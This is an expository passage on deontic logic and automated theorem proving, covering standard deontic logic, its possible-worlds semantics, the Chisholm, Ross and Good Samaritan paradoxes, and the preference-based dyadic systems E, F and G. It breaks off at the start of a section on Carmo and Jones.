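# Logical pluralism and automated theorem proving in deontic logic

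## Obligations as formulas and what theorem provers do with them

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Propositional logic covers what follows from sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", and deontic logic adds "must", "may" and "must not". Philosophers study it for its own sake and for ethics, and it is useful wherever people write rules down, as in law, company policy and computer security. No single system of deontic logic is generally accepted.

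Automated theorem provers are programs that search for proofs without human help. Many strong general-purpose provers exist for classical logic, but few exist for deontic logics. In *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)*, Steen and Fuenmayor (2022) consider it infeasible to build a custom prover for every deontic logic, because each takes a great deal of work to build and the logics keep changing. They propose translating the deontic logics into a single classical logic and reusing existing provers. How well this can work depends on details of both deontic logic and theorem proving, beginning with how an obligation becomes a formula.

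### Standard deontic logic

Suppose you have borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Let r stand for "you return the car by noon". The rule is then Or, which reads "it is obligatory that you return the car by noon". The operators P, for permission, and F, for prohibition, need no separate treatment. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory, and forbidden when its opposite is obligatory:

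- Pp means ¬O¬p
- Fp means O¬p

So F¬r, "it is forbidden not to return the car by noon", is equivalent to Or. O attaches to a whole sentence, not to a person or an act, so Or does not show who owes the car to whom.

Medieval logicians had already noticed that these definitions have the same form as those for necessity and possibility, in which a thing is possible when its opposite is not necessary. The analogy is imperfect because whatever is necessary is true, while people sometimes fail to do what is obligatory. Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of obligation in 1926, but McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* dates the academic discipline from a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright, who built it on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility.

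Standard deontic logic (SDL) is a tidied descendant of von Wright's system. In the catalogue of modal logics it is KD, with the box, the usual sign for necessity, read as "it is obligatory that". Its theorems are all the tautologies of propositional logic together with whatever one can derive from two axioms and two rules:

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Axiom D: Op → ¬O¬p
- Modus ponens: if p and p → q are theorems, so is q
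- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op

K lets you derive one obligation from another when the conditional linking them is itself obligatory. If it ought to be that you refill the tank if you return the car, and you ought to return the car, then you ought to refill the tank. D rules out having both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Given the definition of P, it also means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Necessitation looks odder because it makes every logical truth obligatory, including "you return the car or you do not". Logicians mostly tolerate it because it is convenient to keep SDL within a well-understood family of modal logics. It applies only to theorems, so you can't use it to infer from the fact that you kept the car that you ought to keep it.

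The axioms and rules yield a further rule that is often used in practice. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. Whatever follows logically from something obligatory is therefore also obligatory. For example, a duty to return the car and refill the tank implies a duty to return the car.

Steen and Fuenmayor call the "standard" in Standard Deontic Logic (SDL) a misnomer, because the system has many unwanted properties and is open to many of the well-known "paradoxes" of deontic logic, in which a formal system gives unacceptable results for ordinary-sounding norms. They add that people who formalise norms today usually choose some other deontic logic. SDL is still the starting point for the other systems.

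### Worlds, and what it means for a formula to follow

The usual semantics for SDL uses possible worlds. A world is a complete way things might be, so every sentence is either true or false at it. An accessibility relation links a world w to a world v when v is acceptable by the norms in force at w, meaning that everything obligatory at w happens in v.

Op is true at w exactly when p is true at every world accessible from w.

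Pp is true at a world if p is true at one or more accessible worlds, and Fp is true if p is true at none. SDL requires only that the accessibility relation be serial, meaning that every world has at least one world accessible from it. This condition corresponds to axiom D. If Op is true at w, then seriality guarantees an accessible world where p is true. Since ¬p is false there, O¬p is false at w. Without seriality, w could have no accessible worlds. Op and O¬p would then both be true at w, because no accessible world would make either false, and D would fail. The semantics allows for wrongdoing because a world need not be accessible from itself, so the formula Or can be true at a world where you keep the car.

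A model consists of a set of worlds, a serial accessibility relation on them, and a specification of which basic sentences are true at each world. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model. A set of sentences is consistent if all its members are true together at some world of some model. It is independent if no member follows from the rest, meaning that each member is false at some world where all the others are true.

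The definitions of consistency and independence can also be used to test a translation. If several English sentences are plainly compatible and none follows from the others, then formulas that are inconsistent or redundant mistranslate them. SDL fails this test on the four sentences of Roderick Chisholm's puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours.

Inconsistency does more damage than redundancy. From p one may infer "p or q" for any q, and from "p or q" and ¬p one may infer q, so p and ¬p together imply any sentence. Steen and Fuenmayor point out that an inconsistent formalization of rules about helping your neighbours makes it possible to derive an obligation to kill them. A prover working from such rules would prove any statement it was given, and each proof would be correct. In SDL, two clashing duties, Op and O¬p, are enough to cause this, even without a contradiction about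 the facts, because D turns the pair into a contradiction.

The distinction between local and global assumptions matters a good deal when a computer is involved. A local assumption holds at the world under consideration, usually the actual one, while a global assumption holds at every world in the model. For example, a model might have two worlds. At world 1 you keep the car past noon, so r is false; at world 2 you return it in time, so r is true. Only world 2 is accessible from either world.

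| | Is r true? | Accessible worlds | Is Or true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 (actual) | no | world 2 | yes |
| World 2 | yes | world 2 | yes |

At world 1, both Or and ¬r are true. As local assumptions they are consistent and describe an ordinary breach of duty. If someone instead enters ¬r as a global assumption, it must hold at every world, including the acceptable ones. O¬r then holds everywhere too, so a report that you kept the car has created an obligation to keep it. This obligation contradicts Or in every serial model, so no serial model satisfies both assumptions, and every formula follows from them.

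Other assumptions need to be global. Suppose the friend lives an hour away, so returning the car by noon requires leaving by eleven, written r → l. If this holds at every world, then l holds at every acceptable world, because r does, and it follows that you ought to leave by eleven (Ol). If it holds only locally, Ol does not follow. The conditional is true at world 1 merely because r is false there, and world 2 can still be one where you leave at half past eleven and return the car on time. Anyone who prepares a set of rules for a prover has to decide whether each line is global or local.

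### Provers, proof assistants and model finders

An automated theorem prover takes a list of assumptions and a conjecture, and tries to show that the conjecture must be true whenever the assumptions are. A common method is to add the negation of the conjecture to the assumptions and search for a contradiction. If the prover succeeds, it outputs a proof. A proof assistant checks each step of a proof as a person writes it and rejects steps that do not follow. A model finder searches for an interpretation that makes a set of formulas true, or for a countermodel, which is an interpretation that makes the assumptions true and the conjecture false.

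Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant with both kinds of search attached. Its Sledgehammer command sends the user's current goal to several outside provers, along with hundreds of established facts that look relevant. According to *Hammering Away* (Blanchette 2025), the provers run in parallel with a default limit of 30 seconds. The user does not have to trust these provers, because Sledgehammer typically returns a line of text that Isabelle uses to rebuild the proof through its own kernel, the small core of the program that controls every inference. A mistake in an outside prover therefore makes the reconstruction fail instead of producing a false theorem.

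Nitpick is Isabelle's best-known model finder. Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, in *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL*, explain that it uses another tool, Kodkod, to reduce the search to a problem in propositional logic. The car example shows how this works. With two worlds, there are four yes-or-no questions about which world is accessible from which, and two about where r is true. That makes 64 combinations, and a solver for propositional logic looks for one that fits. The number grows very quickly with more worlds and sentences, but these solvers are very good at such searches. If no combination fits, there is no model of that size, though a larger one may exist.

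Leo-III is a stand-alone automatic prover for the same logic as Isabelle/HOL, and Sledgehammer can call it. It passes parts of its work to provers for simpler logics and reads all the common dialects of TPTP, the standard library of problems and input languages for automated provers.

A theorem prover can establish that a formula follows from the premises by finding a proof, or that it doesn't follow by finding a countermodel. If the program runs out of time before finding either, the question remains open, though it is easy to mistake the failed search for a negative answer.

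A program can work on a question about rules only if the question takes one of these two forms. The simplest case is entailment. To find out whether you ought to leave by eleven, you give a prover the assumptions Or and r → l with the conjecture Ol, and at the same time give a model finder the same assumptions with ¬Ol. To check consistency, you search for a model of all the rules and facts together, and finding one shows that they can all be true at once. The matching proof search tries to derive a falsehood from them, and if it succeeds, they are inconsistent. Provers sometimes discover this by accident, and Blanchette warns that those behind Sledgehammer may find that the background facts are inconsistent, whatever the goal. Checking independence takes one model search per sentence.

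Proving a breach and proving compliance are separate tasks. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that processes personal data around the clock and should be able to check its situation against the European Union's data protection rules. In the car example, a breach is the conjecture Or ∧ ¬r, evaluated at the actual world. A proof of it establishes that you broke the rule, but a countermodel shows only that the recorded facts are compatible with your having kept it. To certify compliance, one has to prove r from the facts. If the record doesn't include when the car came back, neither Or ∧ ¬r nor r can be proved, and a model finder can produce one model in which you are in breach and another in which you are not. Settling the question then requires evidence of when the car came back, which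 more computing time can't supply.

### Classical higher-order logic

Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III both work in classical higher-order logic (HOL), which Alonzo Church set out in 1940 as a theory of functions. Every expression in HOL has a type. The basic types are individuals and truth values, and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. Users can add more basic types, such as moments of time or possible worlds. Types restrict which arguments a function can take, and this prevents the paradoxes that arise when a set can be a member of itself.

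Lambda notation names a function by giving its rule. The expression λn. 4n + 3 denotes the function that takes a number n to 4n + 3, and applying it to 5 gives 23. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church's Type Theory* (2006) gives this example and explains the step that matters most for logic, which is to treat a predicate as a function to truth values. "Is red" takes each individual to true or to false, and the set of red things is that same function. Relations can also be treated as functions. Accessibility, for example, takes a world and returns the set of worlds acceptable from it. A sentence such as r, which is true at some worlds and false at others, can be a function from worlds to truth values, and O can be a function that turns one such function into another. This is the idea behind translating SDL into HOL.

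First-order logic, the classical logic of most textbooks, also has predicates, but its "for all" and "there is" range only over individuals. In HOL they range over predicates, sets and functions as well. For example, first-order logic can use "parent" to define grandparent, great-grandparent and so on, each with its own formula, but it has no formula for "ancestor", which covers an unspecified finite number of generations. HOL can define "ancestor" by quantifying over sets. Ann is an ancestor of Ben if Ben belongs to every set that contains Ann's children and contains the children of all its members.

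This expressive power comes with a loss of decidability. A logic is decidable if some mechanical procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether any given formula is valid. SDL is decidable because any invalid formula with n subformulas fails in some model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, so a program could in principle check all models up to that size. HOL is undecidable because it contains first-order logic, which is already undecidable. Provers can still be sound, and a well-designed one will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may search forever if the conjecture does not follow.

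Proof search is also harder to steer in HOL, because provers depend on unification, the matching of two expressions by filling in their variables, which is undecidable in HOL. Blanchette's guide reports a better success rate on first-order problems than on higher-order ones. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that their case studies often ran efficiently. They argue that many of the problems fall into decidable fragments of HOL, which the provers pass to specialised solvers internally. They built some of the tools themselves, and their judgement is based on the examples they tried, so it may not hold for other rulebooks.

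Expressive power can also shorten a proof. The philosopher George Boolos devised a valid argument with five first-order axioms whose shortest first-order proof, in the kind of calculus that automated provers use, has more steps than anyone could ever write down. In higher-order logic the proof is short. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that today's higher-order provers complete it in milliseconds, but only after a person has supplied one suitable definition, which quantifies over predicates.

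## How standard deontic logic fails on ordinary rules

Some rules apply only to people who have already broken another rule. Deontic logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a library requires readers to return books on time, and to pay a fine if they don't. Data protection law forbids companies to process personal data unlawfully, and requires them to erase any data they have processed that way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, these obligations come up wherever people deal with guilt, apology or compensation, because most people sometimes neglect their duties and it still matters what they do next. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle suggesting that standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations.

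### Chisholm's four sentences

In Steen and Fuenmayor's paraphrase, your neighbours are in trouble, and four things are true:

1. You ought to go and help your neighbours.
2. If you go, you ought to tell them you are coming.
3. If you do not go, you ought not to tell them you are coming.
4. You do not go.

There is nothing strange about this situation. The four sentences are consistent and independent, so their formalisation should be too.

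Let h stand for "you go and help" and t for "you tell them you are coming". The first sentence is Oh and the last is ¬h. In each of the two conditionals, O can apply to the whole conditional or only to its second half, which gives four combinations.

| | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | The set is inconsistent |
| Version 2 | O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
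| Version 3 | h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| Version 4 | h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | Sentences 2 and 3 are both redundant |

Version 1 is the closest to Chisholm's own wording, in which "it ought to be that" comes before the whole of the second sentence but only before the end of the third. The contradiction takes three steps:

- K turns O(h → t) into Oh → Ot, and Oh then gives Ot.
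- ¬h and ¬h → O¬t give O¬t.
- D turns Ot into ¬O¬t, which contradicts O¬t.

Since a contradiction implies every sentence, any obligation follows, including one to kill the neighbours. The three rules are consistent on their own, so a model finder would report them as consistent. The contradiction would appear only when somebody stayed at home and ¬h was added.

Putting O around both conditionals restores consistency but makes the third sentence redundant. If h is true, then ¬h → ¬t is true, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. So h → (¬h → ¬t) is a theorem, and Oh implies O(¬h → ¬t). Oh likewise implies O(¬h → t). The rules "if you don't go, don't tell them" and "if you don't go, tell them" therefore both come out true, so neither is any use to a person who stays at home. Ot also still follows from the first two sentences, so you ought to tell them you are coming even if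 you are not going.

With O inside both conditionals, the second sentence is the redundant one. Since h is false, h → Ot is true, and so is h → O¬t. The set also yields Oh and O¬t, which SDL combines into O(h ∧ ¬t), a duty to turn up unannounced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same effect, known as the pragmatic oddity, using the example of a promise. If you ought to keep your promise, and ought to apologise if you don't, then breaking it leaves you with a duty to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

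### Ross's letter

Several other puzzles depend on the derived rule that if p → q is a theorem, then so is Op → Oq, which deontic logicians call inheritance. Alf Ross raised the earliest of these in 1941. Let m stand for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn the letter".

- m → (m ∨ b) is a theorem.
- By inheritance, Om → O(m ∨ b).

In standard deontic logic, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which you could fulfil by burning it. Hilpinen and McNamara (2013), in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, imagine an offender who pleads that he at least met his obligation to mail or burn the letter.

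The usual defence appeals to conversational implication, which is what a remark suggests beyond what it states. If someone who knows that the keys are in the kitchen tells you they are in the kitchen or the car, the remark is true but misleading, because listeners expect people to be as specific as they can. Hector-Neri Castañeda defended SDL this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would say merely that he ought to mail it or burn it. This seems a good answer to Ross. O(m ∨ b) does not imply Pb, the permission to burn the letter, and anyone who burns it instead of mailing it still violates Om. The extra obligation would cause problems only in a program that gave people credit for each obligation they fulfilled.

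Turning the conversational suggestion into a law of logic would be much worse. "You may have cake or ice cream" normally suggests that you may have either one. If we captured this with the axiom P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), Pp would imply Pq for every q, because inheritance already gives Pp → P(p ∨ q). A single permission would then make everything permissible, and nothing could be obligatory. If Op held, D would give Pp, and the new axiom would then give P¬p, which contradicts Op.

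Giving up inheritance blocks Ross's derivation, but inheritance follows from necessitation and K, so one of those would have to be given up too. A duty to return the car and refill the tank would then no longer imply a duty to return the car. A duty to keep an appointment in New York would no longer imply a duty to travel there, and Hilpinen and McNamara regard such inferences as central to practical reasoning. Some logicians accept these losses. Sven Ove Hansson, who considers inheritance the main source of SDL's paradoxes, has developed systems without it.

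### The Good Samaritan and gentle murder

In Arthur Prior's 1958 puzzle, thieves have robbed Smith, and Jones ought to help him. Let s stand for "Jones helps Smith" and v for "thieves have robbed Smith".

- The duty is O(s ∧ v).
- (s ∧ v) → v is a theorem, so inheritance gives Ov.

So it ought to be the case that thieves have robbed Smith. An obvious reply is that the formalisation is wrong. The robbery gives rise to Jones's duty, but he has no duty to bring the robbery about, so the formula should be v ∧ Os, which does not entail Ov.

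The reply deals with Prior's example but not with a variant that Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. A bank guard ought to know that a robbery is taking place. Let r stand for "a robbery is taking place" and n for "the guard knows that r". Nobody can know something false, so n → r holds as a matter of logic, and On gives Or. We can't move the robbery outside the obligation, because it is part of what the guard ought to know. Some logicians answer that such obligations are conditional, and that the guard ought to know about a robbery if there is one. That sounds right, but the natural SDL formula for it is r → On, which together with r gives On, and then Or.

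James Forrester's 1984 paradox of gentle murder adds a duty that applies only to murderers. Let k stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently". The assumptions are that Smith ought not to murder Jones (O¬k), that if he does, he ought to do it gently (k → Og), and that he does murder Jones (k).

- k and k → Og give Og.
- A gentle murder is a murder, so g → k is a theorem, and inheritance gives Ok.
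- D turns Ok into ¬O¬k, which contradicts O¬k.

Forrester's own rule had O around the whole conditional, O(k → g), so he needed an additional principle to derive Og from it and k. Robinson (1986), in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, calls it a principle of adverbial detachment, and Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, writes it as O(p → q) → (p → Oq). This is not a theorem of SDL. If Smith murders Jones violently, and there are no murders in any acceptable world, then O(k → g) and k are true while Og is false. A defender of SDL can therefore avoid the contradiction by keeping O around the conditional, but then the rule adds nothing to the ban on murder, because O(k → g) follows from O¬k alone. So does O(k → ¬g), which requires Smith to murder Jones violently if he murders him at all. Chisholm's third sentence has the same problem, since it leads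 to a contradiction if O is inside the conditional and adds nothing if O is outside.

Forrester suspected that inheritance was at fault. Without it, Ok no longer follows, but O¬k and Og both remain, and Smith can't do what Og requires without violating O¬k. The weaker logic would not derive this conflict.

Joaquin argues instead that the paradox is ill-formed, because O applies to imperatives, such as "stop", and not to statements that somebody does something. On this view, inheritance fails for statements. For example, "if Amanda's room is dirty, Amanda cleans it" does not entail that if the room ought to be dirty, Amanda ought to clean it. However, this is not a counterexample to SDL's version of the rule, which applies only when the conditional is a theorem. The conditional about Amanda is not a theorem, because whether she cleans a dirty room depends on her. The paradox relies on a conditional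 that holds whatever Smith is like, since a gentle murder is a murder.

### Conflicts of duty

People sometimes make promises they can't all keep. Suppose you have promised Jones that you will meet him now and promised Smith that you won't. Let j stand for "you meet Jones".

The promises give Oj and O¬j, which contradict each other under axiom D, so anyone who thinks real conflicts of duty occur has a reason to reject D. But even without D, the two promises make everything obligatory, a result known as deontic explosion. For any q, j → (¬j → q) is a theorem, so inheritance gives Oj → O(¬j → q). Since Oj holds, K then gives O¬j → Oq, and since O¬j also holds, Oq follows. In the semantics, Oj and O¬j can both hold only at a world with no accessible worlds, where every sentence counts as obligatory.

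The same derivation shows why dropping D doesn't rescue the first version of Chisholm's set, which would still yield Ot and O¬t. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a dilemma shouldn't follow from a story like Chisholm's. Someone who has broken one promise and owes an apology is in a different position from someone who has made two incompatible promises.

To tolerate conflicts, a logic has to give up something more. One candidate is aggregation, the step from Op and Oq to O(p ∧ q), which SDL gets from K and necessitation. Without K and aggregation, Oj and O¬j can both hold without implying a duty to do the impossible. Bas van Fraassen described a problem with this approach in 1973, using an example he credited to Robert Stalnaker. You ought to honour your father or your mother, and you ought not to honour your father, so you ought to honour your mother. The inference seems valid,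 but it requires combining the two premises, which a logic without aggregation can't do.

A natural compromise is to combine two duties only when it is logically possible to fulfil both. Leendert van der Torre showed that this restriction brings back almost all of the explosion. Let q be anything compatible with not meeting Jones, such as giving away all your money.

- By inheritance, Oj gives O(j ∨ q).
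- j ∨ q is compatible with ¬j, so the compromise lets us combine O(j ∨ q) with O¬j.
- j ∨ q and ¬j together imply q, so inheritance gives Oq.

Jörg Hansen's example suggests that inheritance isn't the only problem. Someone has a morning appointment in New York and an afternoon appointment in London, and cannot keep both. Each appointment requires a journey, and the person can just manage both journeys by dashing to the airport. The compromise makes the dash obligatory, although neither appointment requires it.

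Other conflict-tolerant logics restrict inheritance or change the logic of negation so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that causes trouble for all of these approaches. Besides the two promises about Jones, you ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be that if you visit Tom you hand him a letter. Neither duty concerns Jones, but the usual ways of preventing the explosion also block the conclusion that you ought to hand over the letter. More recent systems suspend SDL's principles only for the duties that conflict.

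Defenders of SDL can reply that it was meant only for duties all things considered. If you have agreed to meet a friend for lunch and your child starts choking, the duty to get the child to hospital overrides the duty to meet your friend, so you have only one duty all things considered. That is a reasonable reading of O, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between two promises that matter equally, and SDL can't express that one duty overrides another. Someone has to settle every conflict before writing the formulas, which may be most of the work for a person who wants help with conflicting rules.

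### Testing the defences on Chisholm's set

Conversational implication can explain why a true sentence sounds wrong, as it does with Ross's letter. It can't explain the contradiction in the first version of Chisholm's set, because a contradiction isn't true. It looks more promising against the redundancies, but we would have to accept that "if you don't go, tell them" and "if you don't go, don't tell them" both follow from "you ought to go", and that we fail to notice because nobody would bother to state something so empty. The two pieces of advice would then be equally correct. Hardly anyone would accept that about the neighbours, and a library could not run its fines if its rule for late books were no more correct than the opposite rule.

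The charge of bad formalisation is fair, but SDL allows no better formalisation, since all four placements of O fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all logicians now agree that an operator on single sentences combined with the ordinary arrow cannot represent Chisholm's third sentence.

One could also deny that the four sentences are consistent and independent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no separate reason to deny this, and notes that even if people sometimes contradict themselves when they talk about broken duties, they don't always. A single consistent example is enough to create the problem for SDL.

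Another possibility is to give the obligations dates. Perhaps you ought to tell the neighbours only until it is settled that you aren't going, and ought to keep quiet after that. This is plausible for Chisholm's story, but SDL can't represent obligations that start and stop, and some examples don't involve timing. In one from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, there must be no fence around a holiday cottage, and if there is a fence, it must be white.

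*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists several solutions proposed over the past 50 years, including obligations that change over time and separate treatments of factual and ideal conditions. The paper adds its own, written in a logic programming language, in which one norm can pre-empt another. It argues that because people handle these cases easily, the formal solution should be simple too. Loewer and Belzer explain in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that many logicians have concluded that a conditional obligation needs its own operator, O(q|p), instead of a combination of O and the arrow. SDL's models contain too little information to interpret such an operator. They only divide worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, and if you ought to go, every world where you stay at home is unacceptable, whether or not you told the neighbours to expect you.

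## Conditional obligation by ranking worlds

Ranking worlds can supply the missing information, because it places some worlds where you break a rule above others. Bengt Hansson (not Sven Ove Hansson) introduced this approach to deontic logic in 1969. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, traces the inspiration to rational choice theory, where an agent picks the best available option, or the best of the rest if that one is gone. Likewise, what you ought to do if you stay at home depends on the best worlds where you stay at home, even if all of them are worse than the worlds where you go. Lennart Åqvist, whose bank guard example is a problem for SDL, developed the idea into a family of modal logics, the weakest of which is system E.

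### System E and Chisholm's set

E's models, called preference models, replace SDL's accessibility relation with a betterness relation, which holds between worlds w and v when w is at least as good as v. For any condition p, opt(p) is the set of p-worlds that are at least as good as every p-world.

O(q|p) is true exactly when q is true at every world in opt(p).

Op is short for O(p|⊤), where ⊤ is a tautology and so excludes nothing. P(q|p) means ¬O(¬q|p). E also has a box, and □p means that p is settled, or true at every world in the model. ◇p means that p is true at one or more worlds.

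Chisholm's four sentences need four worlds, ranked from best to worst:

| World | Do you go and help? | Do you tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

To evaluate the rules, we find the best world under each condition:

| Condition | Worlds that satisfy it | opt | What is obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ (no condition) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | going to help |
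| h (you go) | 1, 3 | 1 | telling them |
| ¬h (you don't go) | 2, 4 | 2 | not telling them |

So Oh, O(t|h) and O(¬t|¬h) are all true. If the actual world is world 2, ¬h is also true, so the set is consistent. The set is also independent, because each sentence can be false while the other three are true. Moving world 2 to the top of the ranking makes only Oh false, exchanging worlds 1 and 3 makes only O(t|h) false, and exchanging worlds 2 and 4 makes only O(¬t|¬h) false. If the actual world is world 1 instead, only ¬h is false. Both conditional sentences now have the same form, and the opposite advice, O(t|¬h), is false.

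This solution does not depend on timing, so it also works for the cottage that must have no fence, or a white one if it has any. Worlds without a fence rank first, worlds with a white fence second and the others last. However, E keeps the inference that Ross found odd, because if you mail the letter in all the best worlds, then you mail it or burn it in all of them.

### Why the facts do not produce a duty

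At world 2 you aren't going, and if you aren't going you ought not to tell the neighbours that you are. O¬t is nevertheless false there, and Ot is true, although one would expect to conclude O¬t. Both formulas depend on the best world of all, world 1, where you do tell them.

There are three ways one might get from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one:

- Factual detachment: O(q|p) and p give Oq.
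- Strong factual detachment: O(q|p) and □p give Oq.
- Deontic detachment: O(q|p) and Op give Oq.

E supports strong factual detachment and deontic detachment. Plain factual detachment fails because E uses the same ranking at every world. As *A Note on Nesting in Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2017) points out for the stronger system G, a conditional obligation that holds at one world of a model holds at all of them. A fact that is true at only some worlds therefore can't create a duty.

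We can't simply add factual detachment as an axiom. The best p-worlds are p-worlds, so O(p|p) is a theorem of E, and detachment would turn any true sentence p into an obligation Op. Even without that theorem, Chisholm's set would yield Ot by deontic detachment and O¬t by factual detachment.

The same feature of the semantics is useful because it allows rules to have exceptions. A rule in E can fail when its condition is strengthened. For example, O(t|⊤) is true in the four-world model, but O(t|¬h) is false. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) treats the failure of factual detachment and of this strengthening as the main formal features expected of rules with exceptions.

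It is still a serious drawback for anyone who wants advice. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent (2025) argue in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* that a system without any detachment would have little practical value. They use an example with the structure of Chisholm's set to show that the forms of detachment available in E aren't enough. Here l stands for "the company processes the data lawfully" and e for "the company erases the data". The rules are Ol, O(e|¬l) and, because of a contract with the customer, O(¬e|l). The company has processed some data unlawfully and wants to know whether it must erase them.

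If we enter ¬l as an ordinary fact, Oe does not follow. If we enter □¬l, strong factual detachment gives Oe, but deontic detachment still gives O¬e from the other two rules. Everything then becomes unconditionally obligatory in E, because □¬l leaves no world where the processing is lawful, so Ol can be true only if there are no best worlds. One defence is that nobody can have a duty to do what is no longer possible, so we should delete Ol once the breach is settled. This is reasonable, but somebody or something then has to revise the rules whenever the facts change.

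*Deontic Explanations* instead distinguishes two senses of an unconditional "ought". The ordinary Op tells us what ought to be the case before we know any facts. A new operator, the detached ought, tells us what ought to be the case given a particular fact. A fact p detaches a duty to do q under these conditions:

- O(q|p) and p are both true.
- With p true, q could be true and could also be false.
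- p could have been false.

Requiring that q could be false blocks the step from p and O(p|p) to a duty to make p true, since nobody could violate that duty. In the data example, ¬l lets us detach a duty to erase. O¬e is still true in the older sense, so the two duties don't contradict.

The company still has to know which duty to act on, so Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent define a deliberative obligation, which holds unless a permission with a more specific condition overrides it. With no facts entered, the company ought to process the data lawfully and keep them. Once it has processed them unlawfully, its only deliberative obligation is to erase them. The definition does not resolve the conflict when two rules have unrelated conditions, both conditions are true, and one rule requires what the other forbids. The company then has both obligations.

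They also use E and its relatives to explain why a duty applies. An explanation is a minimal set of rules and facts that entails the duty. For the detached duty to erase, the set contains O(e|¬l), the fact ¬l, and the statements that the company could have complied with the first rule and can either comply with or violate the second. With the ordinary operator, Ol and □¬l together make everything obligatory, so they would count as an explanation of the duty to erase even without the rule about erasure.

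### When there is no best world

If opt(p) is empty, O(q|p) is true for every q, because there is no best p-world where q could fail. This does little harm if p is impossible. But suppose you owe someone compensation, and every payment would be slightly better if it were slightly larger. Then every world has a better one, and under E it is obligatory to pay, obligatory not to pay, and obligatory to burn the money. The same can happen with finitely many worlds if the ranking is circular.

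System F excludes such models by requiring limitedness: if p is true at any world, there must be a best p-world. The corresponding axiom is ◇p → (O(q|p) → P(q|p)), a conditional version of SDL's axiom D. Like D, it rules out conflicts of duty. When p is possible, O(q|p) and O(¬q|p) contradict each other in F, while in E they make everything obligatory under condition p. The data rules with □¬l would also be contradictory in F.

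System G also requires the ranking to be transitive and total. Transitivity means that if w is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as u, then w is at least as good as u. Totality means that of any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other. With these requirements, G supports more inferences about which obligations hold when the facts become more specific. If r is obligatory given p, and q is permitted given p, then r is still obligatory given both p and q.

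*Deontic Explanations* illustrates the difference with a simplified traffic law. In poor visibility, drivers must use low-beam headlights, front fog lights or both. Suppose your low beams have failed. The law permits driving without them, so in G the duty to use at least one of the two still holds, and you must switch on the fog lights. This conclusion does not follow in F. In a tunnel, a further rule allows only low beams, so in G you must also keep the fog lights off. It then follows, correctly, that you can't satisfy both rules.

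These inferences depend on assumptions about value that people may reasonably reject. If you judge each tiny step in a long series to be no worse than the one before, but the last to be much worse than the first, your ranking isn't transitive. Rozplokhas notes that such assumptions are controversial when the ranking represents comparative goodness, and that this is why E and F remain important. Another system, F+(CM), requires transitivity but not totality. Its principle is weaker than G's, since it guarantees that r remains obligatory given p and q only when q and r are both obligatory given p.

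Totality also matters to the choice between optimal and maximal worlds. An optimal p-world is at least as good as every p-world, while a maximal p-world is one that no p-world is better than. The difference appears when two worlds are incomparable. In the case of the incompatible promises to Jones and Smith, this happens if neither keeping the first nor keeping the second is at least as good as the other. No world is then optimal, so everything is obligatory on the first definition. Both worlds are maximal, so you may keep either promise on the second definition. Using maximal worlds avoids the explosion, but only by implying that you have neither duty, which someone who believes in real moral dilemmas won't accept.

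E has the same theorems on both definitions, but the requirements for G differ. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, report that the ranking must be limited, transitive and total with maximal worlds, but need only be limited and transitive with optimal worlds. Totality need not be assumed separately with optimal worlds because, if some sentence is true at just two worlds, limitedness requires one of them to be optimal, and so at least as good as the other. Anyone who believes that some outcomes are incomparable should therefore use maximal worlds.

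### Carmo and Jones's contexts

José Carmo and Andrew Jones published a different repair in 1997, designed for contrary-to-duty obligations. It uses possible worlds but doesn't rank them. Contexts and propositions are both sets of worlds, and a function ob assigns to each context the propositions that are obligatory in it. O(q|p) is true when the set of q-worlds is one of the propositions that ob assigns to the set of p-worlds.

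Since ob could be any such function, the logic depends on the conditions Carmo and Jones place on it. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) uses a version with five conditions. The names below are informal, and the labels are Carmo and Jones's.

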